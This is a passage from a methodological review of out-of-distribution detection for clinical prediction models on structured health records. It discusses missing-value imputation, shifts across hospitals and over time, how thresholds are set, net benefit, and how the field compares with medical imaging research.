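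Azizmalayeri and colleagues excluded patients with missing values from their benchmark, and most other researchers filled in the missing values without measuring how this affected the novelty scores. In the Dutch heart valve study, Azizmalayeri and colleagues used multiple imputation, which predicts a missing value from the patient's other values. A value chosen to fit the rest of the record will probably lower the reconstruction error, making an incomplete record look more typical than it is. Researchers could measure this effect by deleting known values from complete records, filling them in again and comparing the scores.

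In the Dutch readmission study, body mass index was missing for 41% of patients. Two hospitals recorded creatine kinase-MB, a marker of heart damage, but one measured its mass and the other its activity, so Dam and colleagues replaced the value with an indicator of whether staff had measured it. That indicator became the most influential feature in the Amsterdam university hospital's model. The team also removed the counts of measurements, because the hospitals measured at different rates for reasons that probably had little to do with how ill the patients were. These choices make the hospitals look more alike, so testing a detector on the cleaned data would not show how it handles the raw records.

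Only two studies in the table used patients from a later period than the training data, and in one of them, by Burkhart and colleagues, the patients also came from a different hospital. The others mixed the years together. The heart valve data run from 2013 to 2023 and the Dutch readmission data from 2004 to 2023, but the researchers split both by hospital. Research on prediction models suggests that changes over time should be tested separately. The review by Guan and colleagues describes a study of 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland in which mortality models worked well for over a year and then slowly declined. In another study, models of acute kidney injury kept ranking patients well for nine years while their predicted risks became less accurate, partly because the relationship between features and outcome changed. A detector cannot pick up that kind of change.

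Thresholds are another weakness. The benchmark of 24 detectors reports the false positive rate at 95% sensitivity, but finding the threshold for 95% sensitivity requires OOD patients. A hospital preparing for an unknown disease has none, so it must set the threshold on familiar patients and accept whatever sensitivity results.

The Mexican researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of uncertainty in each training period, so that it would flag about 5% of patients like those in training. Among later patients below the threshold, performance was consistently better and hardly changed over time. The flagged patients accounted for most of the errors. The researchers measured performance by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each class and averages the results across classes.

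This is the table's most encouraging result for an uncertainty-based detector, but it may have little to do with unfamiliar patients. Suppose the model is wrong about 200 of 1,000 later patients. A detector that flags the intended 50 can catch at most a quarter of those errors. To catch most of them, it would have to flag more than 100 patients, over twice as many as intended. Many of those could be familiar patients with predicted probabilities near 50%, for whom errors are common anyway. Comparing flagged and unflagged patients with similar predicted probabilities would show whether unfamiliarity or closeness to 50% explains the result.

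The heart valve study also set its threshold in advance, at the 90th percentile of the development data. The share of patients above it was relatively small at two of the five hospitals and substantial at the other three. A hospital that adopts the model and its threshold therefore cannot assume that the threshold will flag a tenth of its patients.

### Measures other than AUROC

Studies still usually compare detectors by detection AUROC, and none of the 13 appears to have calculated whether acting on a flag leads to better decisions. Research on prediction models assesses clinical usefulness more often. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 75 studies of patients with sepsis in intensive care and found some assessment of clinical usefulness in 37 and of calibration in 38. But they judged 45 of the studies to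 be at high risk of bias, and only 27 had tested their model on outside data.

The usual measure of usefulness is net benefit. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds t, then

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor is the harm of an unnecessary treatment relative to the benefit of a necessary one. At t = 20% it is 0.25, so the harm of four unnecessary treatments cancels the benefit of one necessary treatment.

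*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Deep Learning for Prediction of Radiation-Induced Xerostomia* (2026) tests excluding patients with the most uncertain predictions when predicting dry mouth after radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. In one group of patients, excluding the most uncertain 20% raised the net benefit across much of the range of decision thresholds, and by more than excluding 5% did. Most of the uncertainty was aleatoric, so the excluded patients were probably difficult cases more often than unfamiliar ones.

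The net benefit calculation also covers only the patients who remain after exclusion. For example, if a model applied to 1,000 patients at t = 20% gives 100 true and 200 false positives, its net benefit is 0.10 − 0.05, or 0.05. If a detector excludes 200 of those patients, and 72 true and 120 false positives remain among the other 800, the net benefit rises to 0.0525. But if the excluded patients go untreated, the net benefit across all 1,000 is 0.072 − 0.03, or 0.042, which is worse than using the model for everyone. A fair evaluation of a detector would include what happens to the patients it flags.

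### What reviews find, and how imaging compares

Searches found no review of OOD detection on structured health records, so there is no published count to compare with the 13 studies. As a partial check, Azizmalayeri and colleagues described five earlier studies on tabular medical data in their 2023 benchmark paper. Three of the five are in the table. Of the other two, Nicora and colleagues dealt with the reliability of predictions, and Spathis and Hyland with training on data from other hospitals.

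Broader reviews also found little evidence outside imaging. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) found few studies of uncertainty estimates for data other than images, although the available evidence suggested that several methods could work. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* covers literature up to March 2023, before seven of the 13 studies appeared.

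A newer survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025), still focuses heavily on images. It lists 94 open clinical datasets, but almost all its clinical examples of model training involve scans, microscope slides or video. For structured health records, it recommends deep ensembles over Bayesian networks. For detecting unfamiliar patients, this advice conflicts with the results of Ulmer and colleagues, whose ordinary ensembles failed on nearly every withheld group, though it may be sound for estimating uncertainty about familiar patients.

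Medical imaging has its own review of OOD detection, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), which cites detectors for skin lesions and COVID-19 lung damage, among others. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) supplies a set of shared benchmarks, with scripts that split each public dataset into the same in-distribution and OOD images for everyone. One part uses 503 microscope slides from ten domains.

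Imaging's advantage is that its sources of variation are more clearly separated, not that its datasets are larger. The benchmark on health records includes 54,826 patients from eICU alone. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides CT scans by scanner settings across four tasks that predict cancer patients' survival. Because the researchers know what changed, they can study how the same shift affects both the prediction and the chance of detecting the shift. The closest equivalent for health records would be to compare patients from just before and just after a hospital switched to a new laboratory test on a known date. Azizmalayeri and colleagues have published their benchmark's code so that others can add datasets, and they warn against applying its results to records less detailed than those from intensive care.
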